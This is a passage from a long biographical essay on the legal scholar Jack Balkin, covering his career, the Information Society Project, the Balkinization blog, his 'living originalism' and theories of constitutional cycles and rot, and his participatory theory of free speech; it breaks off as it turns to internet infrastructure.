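# Jack M. Balkin: his career, his constitutional and free speech scholarship, and his work on the law of AI

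## Education, academic posts, the Information Society Project and Balkinization

Jack M. Balkin (born 1956) is an American legal scholar and the Knight Professor of Constitutional Law and the First Amendment at Yale Law School. He writes about how to interpret the US Constitution, about free speech online, and about the law of algorithms, robots and artificial intelligence. He founded and directs the Information Society Project (ISP), a centre at Yale Law School that studies law and new information technologies. He founded and edits Balkinization, a group blog on constitutional law.

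The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech and of the press. It binds only the government, so a newspaper that rejects an article or a social media company that deletes a post does not violate it. Much of Balkin's work on technology concerns the power over speech that this leaves to private parties.

### Career

Balkin earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard in 1978 and a law degree there in 1981. He then clerked for Carolyn Dineen King, a judge on the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and spent the years from 1982 to 1984 working on lawsuits at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, a New York law firm. From 1984 to 1988 he taught in Kansas City, his birthplace, at the University of Missouri's campus there. He then taught at the University of Texas until 1994, when he joined the Yale faculty. At Texas he overlapped with Sanford Levinson, a constitutional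 scholar who became a frequent co-author.

Balkin received a Ph.D. in philosophy from Cambridge in 1995, when he had been teaching law for eleven years and already had his post at Yale. In his early years at Yale he taught constitutional law, torts and telecommunications law, as well as more philosophical courses on social theory and the theory of ideology, the subject of his 1998 book *Cultural Software*. In *After the Sack of Jerusalem*, Primus (2023) recalls taking Balkin's First Amendment course as a third-year student and calls it one of the best law courses he ever took. Primus, now a constitutional theorist, adds that he was at first confident in his scepticism about Balkin's main constitutional idea.

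Balkin held Yale's Lafayette S. Foster professorship before the Knight chair. He still had the Foster title while directing the ISP, so he changed chairs no earlier than 1997. He had moved by November 2006, when the law school's magazine introduced him as Knight Professor in an interview he published as *Interview on Blogging and Legal Scholarship with Yale Law Report* (Balkin 2007). The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, a charity named after two brothers who published newspapers, established the newer chair, according to its *Yale Law School Will Train the Next Generation's Leading Legal Journalists*. The foundation supports journalism, which helps to explain why the chair's title singles out the First Amendment. Yale still lists him in the post for 2026–27.

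The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society, elected Balkin a fellow in 2005. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts influential summaries of the law, elected him a member in 2020. The institute's profile credits him with more than 130 articles and with fourteen books as author or editor. In about 2011 he gave the Hugo Black Lecture on freedom of expression at Wesleyan University. Wesleyan's *"First Amendment is an Information Policy" Topic of Hugo Black Lecture* lists the journalist Anthony Lewis and Nadine Strossen, president of the American Civil Liberties Union, among the earlier speakers.

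### The Information Society Project

Balkin founded the Information Society Project in 1997 to study what the internet, telecommunications and other new information technologies mean for law and society. Yale was early, though Berkeley had opened its Center for Law & Technology in 1995. Culture Digitally's *Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society*, on Harvard's counterpart, traces these centres to a change in who taught at elite law schools. From the 1970s on, professors there increasingly thought of themselves as university scholars and less as trainers of practitioners, and many believed that nobody should study law in isolation. Those who took an interest in media and technology set up centres. On this account, the best-read social scientists on campus "had no Ph.D." Balkin has one, but otherwise fits the description.

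This explains why Yale acquired such a centre in the 1990s better than it explains why Balkin wanted to run it. In the 2006 interview, he said briefly that he was interested in the relationship between the internet, democracy and free speech. The ISP was publishing online well before Balkin had a blog. *Yale Information Society Project* (Pacifici, 2002) describes a site with working papers, policy news and LawMeme, a searchable weblog where law students commented on legal and technical issues.

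Resident fellows do much of the centre's research. Most have just finished a law degree or a doctorate and want time to write before they look for a permanent post. The 2009–10 call, as circulated by former fellow Michael Zimmer in *Follow the Library 2.0 Symposium at Yale Law School*, was for people interested in "careers in teaching and public service". The 2026–27 call asks for applicants pursuing an academic career. Otherwise the fellowships have changed little in seventeen years. An executive director runs the centre day to day under Balkin. Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, held the job from 2008 to 2011, followed by Margot Kaminski, and Chinmayi Arun has held it since 2022.

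Several past fellows have shaped technology law and policy. Yochai Benkler wrote *The Wealth of Networks*, on how people produce information together without a firm or a market to organise them. Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron are among the leading American scholars of privacy, and Mary Anne Franks drafted a model law against the distribution of intimate images without consent. Beth Simone Noveck led the Obama White House's work on open government. The ISP deserves only part of the credit, because it has gathered people at least as much as it has trained them, and some had made their reputations before they arrived. Mike Godwin, for example, had been the first staff lawyer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, long before he came to Yale.

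The ISP's other main activity is holding conferences, which in the early years often led to books. A 2004 meeting on cybercrime led to *Cybercrime: Digital Cops in a Networked Environment*, which Balkin edited with five others. The largest effort of this kind began with the 2006 conference on Access to Knowledge, a social movement whose members believe that overly strict control of knowledge, especially through intellectual property law, holds back human development and can infringe human rights. The ISP tried to give the movement an intellectual framework. For several years its fellows worked with partner institutions in Egypt, Brazil and other countries, and the workshops produced a series of books, including volumes on Brazil and India. This work was some distance from the First Amendment, because it concerned access to information in countries where American constitutional law has no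 force, and those restricting access were often owners of patents and copyrights.

Balkin also directs two programmes that focus more on the press and the courts. The Knight Law and Media Program began with a $2.5 million grant from the Knight Foundation, which required Yale to raise matching funds for a permanent $5 million endowment. Steven Brill, the founder of Court TV and *The American Lawyer*, also donated. The plan included courses, research fellowships, summer internships and career advice for law students, and a yearly training session for working journalists.

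The second is the Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who helped defend *The New York Times* when the Nixon administration tried to stop it publishing the Pentagon Papers, gave $3 million to set it up, according to the Yale Daily News. Yale Law School put the ISP in charge of administering it (*Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression Will Promote Freedom of Speech*, 2011). Part of the money went to the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic, which Yale students had started in 2009. Under supervision, law students there represent journalists, news organisations, activists and researchers free of charge. In 2011 they mostly litigated over access to government information. Visiting teachers had led the clinic, and the gift paid for a permanent faculty member. Balkin, who teaches in the clinic, expected it to take on more cases about the rights of bloggers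 and online journalists as it grew.

In Yale Law School's announcement, Abrams described the defence of free expression as growing out of distrust of nearly every government attempt to forbid, penalise or compel speech. That description fits the clinic's work, where the opponent is usually a public agency. It also fits a later project that Abrams directed at the institute, with Stanton Foundation funding, on the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press. According to the project's announcement, which the free speech group FIRE carried, the speech guarantee has had nearly all the attention. The ISP also houses work on the questions that Balkin went on to ask about social media companies and AI. Distrust of government is less help with those questions, because the party with the power is often a private firm and the proposed remedy is often a law.

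AI now comes first among the subjects for which the centre recruits. In its call for 2026–27 resident fellows, the Information Society Project (2025) especially encouraged projects on AI and on the digital public sphere, in which it included freedom of speech, content moderation, privacy, antitrust and algorithmic governance. It offered a salary of $70,000, benefits and a travel stipend for one year, with a possible second. It required fellows to write at least two scholarly works a year and spend three full days a week in New Haven.

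The events calendar has a similar slant. In February 2026 the Information Society Project advertised a talk by Alicia Solow-Niederman of George Washington University on the demand side of AI, and around the same time John Wihbey spoke there on AI, social media and how to govern them. The weekly Ideas Lunches cover a wider range of topics. At one, students and fellows from a clinic on gender and reproductive justice presented their work. Judging by these events and the fellowship call, the ISP contributes to AI law mainly as a host, giving younger scholars time and an audience and letting them choose their own positions.

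### Balkinization

The blog grew out of Revenge of the Blog, a conference the ISP held in the autumn of 2002. It was one of the first academic conferences on blogging, and its speakers included Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo and Glenn Reynolds, a Tennessee law professor who wrote the popular blog Instapundit. In early January 2003, at the annual convention of American law schools, Balkin met Reynolds again, along with Eugene Volokh, who had started a group blog called the Volokh Conspiracy. Over drinks or dinner (Balkin has told it both ways), Reynolds told Balkin that he would be good at blogging. According to Balkin (2013), in *The 10th Anniversary of Balkinization*, the blog officially began on 10 January 2003, and the first substantive posts, about the thirtieth anniversary of the abortion decision *Roe v. Wade*, followed on 13 January. This is why both dates are given as the founding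 date.

Balkin at first wanted a way around newspaper editors. He told the German constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog in *Blogging is a way of changing the relations of authority* (2014) that a law professor who wanted to address the public had to write an opinion piece. A newspaper might take one a year, after weeks of waiting and with cuts. Interviews were little better, because the reporter decided which remark mattered. On a blog he could say what he thought was important, and journalists could quote it. He soon found that he cared less about the wider public than he had supposed and wanted to write about scholarly questions.

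Balkin wrote Balkinization alone for a year and a half, signing his posts "JB", as he still does. He found solo blogging hard work and doubted that it could last. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at Chicago, wrote the first guest post. Balkin invited several friends to join in July 2004, and by the end of that summer Balkinization was a group blog. Its writers were nearly all American liberals. They posted free-standing essays, usually of one or two thousand words but sometimes of five thousand, and left out the gossip and popular culture found on other law blogs. The blog took no advertising apart from pictures of its contributors' books. Balkin noticed that some professors joined to get their book into the margin and stopped after a post or two, so he began asking contributors to promise to keep posting.

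Balkinization became well known for its posts on torture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, wrote memos that defended harsh interrogation of prisoners and claimed very broad powers for the president. Much of this reasoning was secret, so Marty Lederman, who had worked in that office, wrote long posts that reconstructed the administration's arguments from what had leaked or could be inferred, and then rebutted them. Balkin wrote on the same issues and on the government's domestic surveillance. By 2006, when Congress was drafting the Military Commissions Act, which set up special courts for terrorism suspects, people were sending the two of them successive drafts of the bill. Because they were blogging rather than writing law review articles, which can take a year or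 more to appear, they were able to explain what had changed and which clauses threatened civil liberties while there was still time to amend them.

Balkin said in the 2006 interview that the blog had been averaging about 60,000 readers a month, and that the figure rose to well over 100,000 that September, partly because of the posts on the bill. It then settled at around 80,000, which he pointed out was a single day's traffic for the most popular blogs. Balkinization (2008) reported that the blog had more than three million visitors in its first five years.

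It is harder to say whether these readers amounted to influence. Harold Hongju Koh, then the dean of Yale Law School, told the Yale Daily News that the blog had "helped to change the face of legal communication and scholarship", and Levinson called it a must-read on torture for people on either side. But Koh was Balkin's dean, and Levinson was his co-author and wrote for the blog. Citations are better evidence. JB (2008), in *Citation Counts to Balkinization in Law Reviews*, counted one law review citation to the blog in 2003, three in 2004, fourteen in 2005, 36 in 2006 and 49 in 2007, though some 2007 issues had not yet appeared. Orin Kerr had found a similar rise for the Volokh Conspiracy, so part of the increase must reflect legal scholars' growing willingness to cite blogs in general, as Balkin also concluded.

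Balkin also used the blog as what he called a scratch pad for his research. He drew on a series of posts about what he named the national surveillance state, meaning government that relies on collecting and analysing information, for an article with Levinson and then for a lecture at the University of Minnesota. He also said that blogging taught him more about how the internet affects public debate than reading about it could have. In the interview he described bloggers as people who "route around" the gatekeepers of the mass media while also "glomming onto" what those media publish, by quoting and criticising it. Both terms are important in his theory of free speech, so the blog gave him a daily example of the kind of speech the theory describes.

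He was less sure of blogging's value as academic work. In 2006 he expected law schools to come to see it as a hybrid of scholarship, teaching and service. By 2014 he considered it only service to the profession and the wider world, as he told Verfassungsblog. He did not expect blogs to replace law reviews, which also influence tenure decisions.

In the 2010s the blog increasingly held symposiums, in which a group of invited writers discuss a book or topic over days or weeks. One in 2014 discussed the third volume of Bruce Ackerman's constitutional history *We the People*. A 2022 series, LevinsonFest, honoured Levinson, and for the blog's twentieth anniversary Balkin asked more than thirty people to write on the state of constitutional theory. He explained in Balkinization (2023) that the blog uses the format because law reviews review fewer books than they used to and because a symposium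 brings in far more writers than the regular contributors.

One of those anniversary essays, *A Constitutional Blog in Constitutional Time* (Pozen, 2023), bluntly assessed the blog itself. David Pozen, a Columbia law professor and occasional contributor, had read every post as a student between 2004 and 2007. He wrote that most of his own students had never heard of the site and that the great majority of posts drew fewer than 200 views. The blog had received more than 1.1 million visitors in the year to October 2008. That figure counts visits to the whole site over a year, while the other counts readers of single posts, and Pozen grants that he has no directly comparable data. Still, the difference in measurement probably doesn't fully explain such a wide gap.

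Some of Pozen's explanations would apply to any blog of that age. Readers moved to Twitter and podcasts, and newer sites such as Lawfare and Just Security competed for the same audience, while Balkinization kept its old layout and mismatched fonts. Other explanations are specific to constitutional law. The Bush administration had relied on hidden legal theories that experts could uncover. Donald Trump broke norms openly and had little constitutional theory to expose, so the blog's contributors had less opportunity to use the skill that had made it valuable. Younger legal scholars on the left, meanwhile, were moving toward the Law and Political Economy Project, a network more interested in antitrust, finance and labour law than in the Constitution. Balkinization has since moved somewhat in the same direction, and in September 2026 it held a symposium on the global political economy of AI.

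Pozen's remaining explanation is the Supreme Court. In the Bush and Obama years, a contributor could at least imagine that journalists and advocates might carry a good argument from the blog to a justice or a clerk. Pozen thinks that hope is now laughable. He writes that the conservative majority has no interest in the arguments of liberal academics, even when they are made in the language of originalism, the view that the Constitution's meaning was fixed when it was adopted and binds interpreters today. "They cite Baude, not Balkin," he writes, referring to William Baude, an originalist whom conservatives read with sympathy. Balkin also calls himself an originalist, and has spent much of his career arguing that the method leads to liberal results more often than its usual defenders admit.

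## How Balkin reads the Constitution, and what his critics say

Balkin came to originalism late, after two decades of writing about how legal ideas change as people use them. His most general work on the subject is *Cultural Software* (1998), a book about ideology. He wanted to avoid two existing uses of the word "ideology". Some scholars use it neutrally, for any worldview. Others use it for the false beliefs that reconcile people to injustice, and then have to explain how they escaped those beliefs themselves.

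He starts from small units instead of whole worldviews. People make sense of the world with a stock of skills, metaphors, stories and rules of thumb, which he calls their cultural software. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's term "memes" for the units that pass from mind to mind. *Why Jack Balkin Is Disgusting*, a review of the book, gives handshakes, melodies and clichés as examples. Some memes spread better than others, so the stock evolves without anyone planning it. In a passage posted online as *Cultural evolution*, Balkin writes that these tools "simultaneously enable and limit our understanding". They have ideological effects when they help to create or sustain injustice. A tool that has such effects in one setting may be harmless in another.

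Balkin accepts in another excerpt, *Of transcendancy of memes*, that this definition needs some standard of justice. He argues that all criticism of ideology relies on an idea of justice that no culture fully realises. Mootz rejects that step, and argues that the productive parts of the theory were already central to the work of Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation. Wolcher complains of "overworked metaphors". The metaphors are probably the most dispensable part of the theory, since little in Balkin's constitutional writing depends on memes. Much of that writing does depend on his claim that an idea can serve different political sides at different times.

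He calls this ideological drift. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan called the Constitution colour-blind to condemn racial segregation. A century later, opponents of affirmative action used the same phrase against programmes meant to help Black Americans. Conservatives had spent decades using originalism against liberal Supreme Court decisions before Balkin took it up, and his own version looks like a deliberate attempt to produce the same kind of drift.

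### Joining originalism to living constitutionalism

In *Living Originalism* (2011), Balkin calls originalism and living constitutionalism "two sides of the same coin." Living constitutionalism is the view that constitutional law properly changes as society changes, and most lawyers treat it as the opposite of originalism. The book grew out of a 2007 article. According to Driver's *A Review of "Living Originalism" by Jack M. Balkin*, the article caused a stir because a scholar with impeccable liberal credentials seemed to have suddenly converted to originalism.

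Like ordinary originalists, Balkin begins with what the Constitution's words meant when they were adopted. Article IV, for example, promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence", which in 1787 meant riots and uprisings. In his view, nobody may apply the clause to violence in the home just because the phrase has changed its meaning.

He then distinguishes the original meaning of the words from their "original expected application", which is how the people who adopted them expected them to be applied. For example, the Eighth Amendment bans cruel and unusual punishments, but Americans in 1791 accepted flogging. In Balkin's view, later judges must enforce the ban but need not follow the 1791 opinion of flogging.

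In Balkin's reading, how far the Constitution's words decide a question depends on how specific they are. A president must be at least 35, and no argument about a gifted thirty-year-old's maturity can override a rule that definite. "Equal protection of the laws" is abstract, so an interpreter has to identify the principles behind it and apply them. Balkin assumes that adopters who chose abstract language meant to leave work for later generations.

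That work is constitutional construction, and it makes up most of constitutional law. Courts do it when they develop doctrine, and Congress and presidents do it when they pass landmark statutes and build institutions. Balkin calls the whole theory framework originalism, which treats the text as a framework that makes politics possible and living constitutionalism as the process of filling it in. In *The Framework Model and Constitutional Interpretation* (2015), he extended the idea from the U.S. Constitution to constitutions in general.

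### The argument about abortion

Balkin first tried the method on a hard case, the right to abortion. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) had protected abortion as part of a right to privacy, which the Constitution does not mention, and even some supporters of legal abortion thought the decision was poorly reasoned. In *Abortion and Original Meaning* (2007), Balkin tried to ground the right to abortion in the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the Civil War.

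Balkin concedes that the Fourteenth Amendment's adopters did not expect it to apply to abortion. But they wrote a general guarantee of equal protection, and he finds behind it a principle of equal citizenship. That principle forbids class legislation, meaning laws that single out a group for special burdens without a good public reason, as well as laws that create a caste or keep a group subordinate. The adopters had in mind the Black Codes, with which Southern states tried to keep freed slaves in near-servitude, but the words they chose are not limited to race. Balkin concludes that laws making abortion a crime violate the principle because they compel women to bear children and help to keep them dependent.

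Balkin criticised *Roe*'s trimester system and argued that the right to abortion is two separate rights. The first lets a woman end a pregnancy that endangers her life or health. The second lets her decide whether to become a mother at all. This second right lasts only for a reasonable time, and legislatures have some room to set the limit.

Balkin's argument is most open to attack where it applies the principle to women. Many of the amendment's adopters saw nothing wrong with laws that put a wife under her husband's legal control. Balkin treats their view as an expected application of the principle. An opponent can answer that it is good evidence that they adopted a narrower principle than he says. The result depends on how broadly the principle is described, and the phrase "equal protection" does not settle that. The argument also needs some answer to the claim that abortion laws exist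 to protect the fetus and are not about the status of women.

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and addressed the sex-equality argument in one paragraph. The majority counted the states that treated abortion as a crime in 1868. *The History of History and Tradition* argues that this method ties the Fourteenth Amendment to its ratifiers' expectations and practices, an approach the Court had repudiated when it ended school segregation in 1954. Sachs (2025), an originalist, defends the result on the ground that the amendment secured old rights and did not license judges to craft new ones, which leaves today's voters with more choices. The two sides disagree over almost exactly the distinction Balkin drew in 2007.

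### Objections from both sides

Eric Segall, a law professor and persistent critic of originalism, admires much of Balkin's work and calls its descriptions of constitutional law as accurate as any he has read. But in *Labels Matter*, Segall (2021) objects to Balkin calling his theory originalism. He argues that if judges may use modern standards to apply broad principles, the theory is not originalism "in any meaningful sense", and that the label has clouded the debate.

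He thinks the confusion did harm. At her Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 2010, Elena Kagan said that the framers sometimes laid down specific rules and sometimes broad principles, and that in applying both "we are all originalists". Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh later quoted her at their own hearings, and William Baude relied on her words to argue that originalism is already American law. Segall doubts that Kagan would have said it without Balkin's work, though he admits that this is "rank speculation". A Federalist Society paper counts Balkin among liberals who have abandoned their old views to become originalists. Siegel (2013), in *Jack Balkin's Rich Historicism*, had already questioned the political consequences of embracing originalism, which he called the "O" word.

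Originalists complain instead that the theory constrains too little. In Law & Liberty's *Jack Balkin on Originalism and Living Constitutionalism*, Michael Rappaport argues that Balkin reasons backwards. Nearly all originalists think the original meaning is simply what the document means, whether or not anyone likes it. Balkin, he says, thinks living constitutionalism is a good idea and so picks a theory of meaning thin enough to allow it. *The Democratic Deficit of Living Originalism* adds that a thin meaning leaves a vast area for construction, in which unelected judges can override legislatures on grounds that have little to do with the text. But Segall quotes Randy Barnett, a leading libertarian originalist, agreeing with nearly everything Balkin says about original meaning and sympathising with his conclusion on abortion. Berman, in a reply to the 2007 article, objected that Balkin had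 mischaracterised contemporary originalism.

Balkin replies to Rappaport that everyone has to choose what to count as meaning. "Meaning" can cover a word's definition, its associations, its purpose and the results people expected from it, and "There is no natural and value-free way to make this selection," he writes. He chooses the thin version because a constitution has to serve generations who do not share its adopters' outlook, and "not everything can be settled at the outset". This is a fair reply, because Rappaport also needs a reason for counting more of the historical context as meaning, and he seems unlikely to find one in a dictionary. But it does not show that Balkin's choice is the right one.

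Balkin can answer the objection to the label by pointing out that his framework does rule things out. Each state has two senators, for example, and no court may change that number, even if it is unfair to California. He also keeps the text central for a reason that has little to do with judges. Abolitionists and suffragists appealed to the Constitution's words against the courts of their day, and they could do so because the text belonged to them as much as to lawyers. He develops this thought in *Constitutional Redemption* (2011), where he argues that a constitution that once protected slavery can claim people's loyalty only if they believe that later generations can fulfill its promises. He calls that belief a faith and grants that it could be misplaced.

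Rappaport and Balkin disagree on substance, namely how far history decides cases under abstract clauses. Segall and Balkin differ mainly over what the word "originalism" does in public argument, and on that point Segall has the better argument. Courts seldom hear cases about clauses as definite as the one on senators. In the cases they do hear, a judge following Balkin will usually reason much as a living constitutionalist would, while conservatives still benefit from his use of their word. Solum (2019), in *Originalism Versus Living Constitutionalism*, regrets that arguments about definitions often displace arguments about merits, and Balkin's choice of title made that almost certain.

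### Partisan entrenchment

Balkin argues that if the text constrains judges so loosely, politics must constrain them, working slowly through appointments. Levinson and Balkin (2001), in *Understanding the Constitutional Revolution*, call this process partisan entrenchment. A party that holds the White House appoints judges who share its views on the main constitutional questions. Over time these appointments shift the median justice and the lower courts, and doctrine changes with them. If many seats fall vacant together, doctrine changes abruptly. Franklin Roosevelt appointed eight justices between 1937 and 1941, and the Court stopped obstructing the New Deal, his programme of economic regulation and relief.

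Bruce Ackerman, Balkin's colleague at Yale, explains the same events differently. In his theory of constitutional moments, a party proposes laws that existing doctrine forbids, voters return it to power, it enacts the laws, and its opponents accept them when they next hold power. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* summarises the theory this way and describes as controversial its claim that such a moment can change the Constitution without a formal amendment. Ackerman still defended the New Deal and the civil rights era as "self-conscious acts of popular sovereignty" in *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three* (2014).

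The theories differ most over legitimacy. For Ackerman, a successful constitutional moment gives the new doctrine the people's authority. Balkin and Levinson claim only that partisan entrenchment is roughly democratic, and say it doesn't guarantee that the new doctrine is right. *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026) describes defenders of Donald Trump using Ackerman's idea to justify his second-term programme, and rejects the attempt. Nobody could use the theory of partisan entrenchment that way, because it holds that winning elections explains a change in the law but doesn't justify it.

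*Dobbs* fits the theory closely, since Trump had appointed three of the five justices who voted to overrule *Roe*. But Trump had lost the popular vote in 2016, which makes "roughly democratic" somewhat harder to defend. In *What Teles Can Tell Us About Constitutional Change*, Balkin also conceded, in agreement with the political scientist Steven Teles, that a movement can entrench itself in civil society as well as in the courts, perhaps almost as lastingly.

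### Constitutional rot and the three cycles

Balkin and Levinson define a constitutional crisis narrowly, as a struggle for power that the Constitution is about to fail to contain. This can happen because officials openly defy it, obeying it leads to disaster, or people disagree about it so violently that they turn to force. Such crises are rare. When people asked during Trump's first year in office whether the country was in one, Balkin (2017) argued in *Trumping the Constitution* that it was instead in a period of constitutional rot, and that Trump was a symptom of it.

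A republic rots gradually, as its government becomes less responsive to the public and its officials care less about the common good, even if elections and courts carry on as before. The New York Times' *Have Elon Musk and Donald Trump got the US embroiled* compares a crisis to an acute event and rot to a chronic illness. Balkin names four causes of rot, his "Four Horsemen": inequality of wealth, polarisation, loss of trust, and policy disasters such as the Iraq War. Advanced rot can bring on a crisis, and he thought that the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 appeared to qualify as one. He admits that the idea of rot is relative, because the United States has never been fully democratic and any decline is from an arrangement that was already unjust in many ways.

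*The Cycles of Constitutional Time* (2020) combines rot with two other cycles. Balkin gives a short version in *Rot and Renewal*. American politics passes through long regimes, about six so far, in which one party wins most elections and sets the agenda even for its opponents. Staggered elections and life terms for judges make such dominance hard to win and hard to end. The New Deal regime lasted from 1933 to 1981, and Ronald Reagan's followed. Polarisation follows a longer cycle. It peaked around 1900, reached its low in the 1930s and has climbed since the 1970s. Balkin takes the regime theory from the political scientist Stephen Skowronek, as *The Presidency in Historical Time* (2021) also points out.

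Balkin argued that the Reagan regime was ending while polarisation and constitutional rot were near their height. He saw the closest parallel in the 1890s, the end of the Gilded Age, which gave way to Progressive Era reforms. He hoped for a second Progressive Era, most likely with the Democrats dominant. He noted that each party now has a pro-business wing and a populist wing that agree on cultural identity but disagree on economics. He argued that as the electorate became less white, both parties would have reason to build multiracial coalitions, economic questions would become more prominent, and members could again make deals across party lines.

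William Mayer, a political scientist, questioned the forecast of a Democratic era. Levinson, in *Cock Eyed Optimist Meets Chicken Little* (2020), said he was less optimistic than his co-author. Balkin insisted that the cycles were not a law of history. After the Capitol attack, he set out three possible paths in *How to Do Constitutional Theory While Your House Burns Down* (2021): a new Democratic regime, a Trumpist revival with victory in 2024 or 2028, or a long interregnum in which neither party could dominate. The path he hoped for required Democrats to change the Senate's filibuster rule, which lets a minority block most bills, then pass voting rights laws and keep winning elections.

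Democrats failed to change the rule in 2022 and Trump won in 2024, so the hopeful forecast has failed so far. It is less clear which of the other paths the country is on. Waldman points out that in 2024 the party in power lost the White House for the third presidential election in a row, which had not happened since the 1800s. That looks more like an interregnum than lasting Republican dominance, and it strengthens the comparison with the Gilded Age. Republicans have also gained non-white voters, as Balkin said they would have to, but polarisation has not softened as he expected. Balkin's theory allows for all three outcomes, which makes it hard to refute and more useful for diagnosis than for prediction.

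Balkin's tone has changed accordingly. In *The Big Picture* (April 2025), he did not forecast a progressive era. He wrote that the central problem of the age was whether the country could escape from rot at all, and he feared that the public might "actively welcome" authoritarianism. The country had renewed itself twice before, he wrote, but the first renewal followed a civil war, and the second came amid a world war and a depression, in a period of reform that abandoned African Americans. He also warned that courts move too slowly to stop a president determined to break the rules. In *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*, Farrier (2026) described a judiciary under extraordinary pressure from waves of litigation and a record number of emergency applications to the Supreme Court.

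The most serious challenge to Balkin's theory of cycles now comes from Skowronek, and Balkinization held a symposium on it in April 2026. In *The Adaptability Paradox* (2025), Skowronek argues that the Constitution recovered from earlier upheavals partly because it still excluded many people, which allowed those it included to agree on a new settlement. In his view, the civil rights revolution ended both the exclusions and this capacity to recover. Skowronek (2026) put the question to the blog's readers in *Has American Democracy Outstripped Its Constitutional Accommodations?* If he is right, Balkin's precedents are little help, because the calm, bipartisan politics of the 1930s depended on leaving Southern segregation alone. Elizabeth Beaumont, a contributor to the symposium, replied that the civil rights era produced a partly successful new settlement, and that inequality, the digital revolution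 and the growth of executive power explain much of the present trouble. She added that democracies with very different constitutions show similar strains. Her account is compatible with Balkin's hope for another renewal, but two renewals in more than two centuries are weak evidence of a cycle.

### History as legal argument

In *Memory and Authority* (2024), Balkin turned from the Constitution's history to the ways lawyers use history. Constitutional lawyers rely on a few standard forms of argument, often called modalities, such as arguments from text, the structure of government, precedent and consequences. Balkin contends that lawyers use history to support all of these forms, rather than as a separate one, and that the form of argument affects what they look for. Someone arguing from the text consults old dictionaries, while someone arguing from national character tells the story of Lincoln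 or the civil rights movement. The claim recalls *Cultural Software*, with legal arguments as the tools that lead people to see some things and miss others.

Lawyers are also selective about whose views from the past they cite. They quote James Madison as an honoured authority and pass over the women and Black Americans who argued about the Constitution when they could not vote. Balkin concludes that originalists and living constitutionalists are doing much the same thing, building a memory of the past that gives authority to a present position.

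Law & Liberty's *The Rule of Historicist Judges?* objects that Balkin's real aim is to deny the text, as its authors and ratifiers understood it, any special status among historical arguments. The objection has some force because Balkin calls himself an originalist. He still holds that the original meaning binds, but it will decide fewer cases if lawyers may properly use more kinds of history.

The book has held up well as a description of what judges do. In *Trump v. Barbara*, the Supreme Court considered the president's order denying citizenship to children born in the United States if their parents lacked authorisation or long-term residence. The briefs were almost entirely originalist, but Fox (2026) reports in *Pluralist Modalities in Originalist Clothing* that the justices moved among many kinds of reasoning at oral argument and seldom acknowledged the shift.

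## Free speech online and the duties of companies that hold personal data

Balkin's theory of free speech grew out of the same view of the mind as *Cultural Software*. If people think with tools they pick up from others, it matters a great deal who gets to make and alter those tools. In *Digital Speech and Democratic Culture* (2004), Balkin argued that free speech exists to promote a democratic culture, in which ordinary people, and not just political, economic or cultural elites, have a fair chance to help make the meanings that shape them. People don't vote on such a culture but take part in it by singing, gossiping, mocking, copying and arguing, all of which Balkin counts as exercises of freedom.

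### Participation and deliberation

He was arguing against the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who held that free speech chiefly serves self-government. Meiklejohn's model was a town meeting, where time is short and citizens have to reach a decision, so the aim is that "everything worth saying shall be said", not that everyone speaks. Later scholars in this tradition, such as Owen Fiss and Cass Sunstein, worried that the handful of people who owned television could slant the news, leave out whole issues or crowd out serious discussion with entertainment. They thought government could therefore rightly limit concentrated ownership, require programmes on public affairs and open the airwaves to more speakers.

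Balkin thinks this view made sense when few people could broadcast and everyone else could only watch, but he objects that it treats most speech as marginal to the First Amendment. Meiklejohn protected novels and paintings because they help people vote wisely. Robert Bork, a conservative who also started from democracy, concluded that art with no political content deserves no protection. Fiss dismissed the choice between *The Love Boat* and *Fantasy Island*, two light television series, as trivial. Balkin considers popular culture central to free speech because culture shapes people's lives at least as much as law does. His theory also gives a direct reason to protect instrumental music, which is hard to describe as deliberation.

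Balkin thinks the internet made this kind of participation hard to overlook but did not create it. He considers routing around and glomming on, the two habits he later described in bloggers, typical of online speech. A band routes around the gatekeepers when it puts its songs on its own site. People who glom on to someone else's work may build something new from it as well as comment on it, and they leave the original free for others to use. One of his examples is *The Phantom Edit*, a *Star Wars* film that a fan recut to remove as much as possible of an irritating character, Jar Jar Binks. The director, George Lucas, said this was fine until people started selling it.

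Cheap copying also opened world markets to media companies, which then wanted tighter control. Balkin noticed that these companies read the First Amendment broadly when they fought regulation of their cable and broadband networks, but narrowly when critics complained that copyright was stifling speech. He thought both positions defended property. He compared this with the late nineteenth century, when business lawyers turned the abolitionists' ideal of free labour into a defence of sweatshops. He called his own time a Second Gilded Age, sixteen years before he used the comparison in *The Cycles of Constitutional Time*.

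Balkin's theory works best for art and entertainment, and is less useful when one person's participation drives out another's. A mob that copies a woman's photographs and mocks her until she leaves a site is also "glomming on", in Balkin's phrase, and the site may have no equivalent of the chair who keeps order at a town meeting. Balkin could answer that everyone must have a fair chance to take part, but someone would have to ensure that fairness, and the First Amendment gives courts almost no role in doing so on a privately owned site.

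He has since become gloomier. Balkin (2023) wrote that propaganda, conspiracy theories and the scarcity of attention had put growing pressure on the usual justifications for free speech. He thought it far more important to regulate the data-driven businesses that now govern so much of what people say to each other than for courts to change the rules on incitement, defamation and false speech, as some scholars wanted.

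### From speakers to infrastructure

Balkin had reached part of that conclusion by 2004, when he predicted that free speech would depend more and more on how engineers, legislatures and agencies designed the networks, and that judges would never decide the most important questions. Over the next fourteen years he extended his analysis to what governments want from the companies that run the networks and what those companies know about their users.

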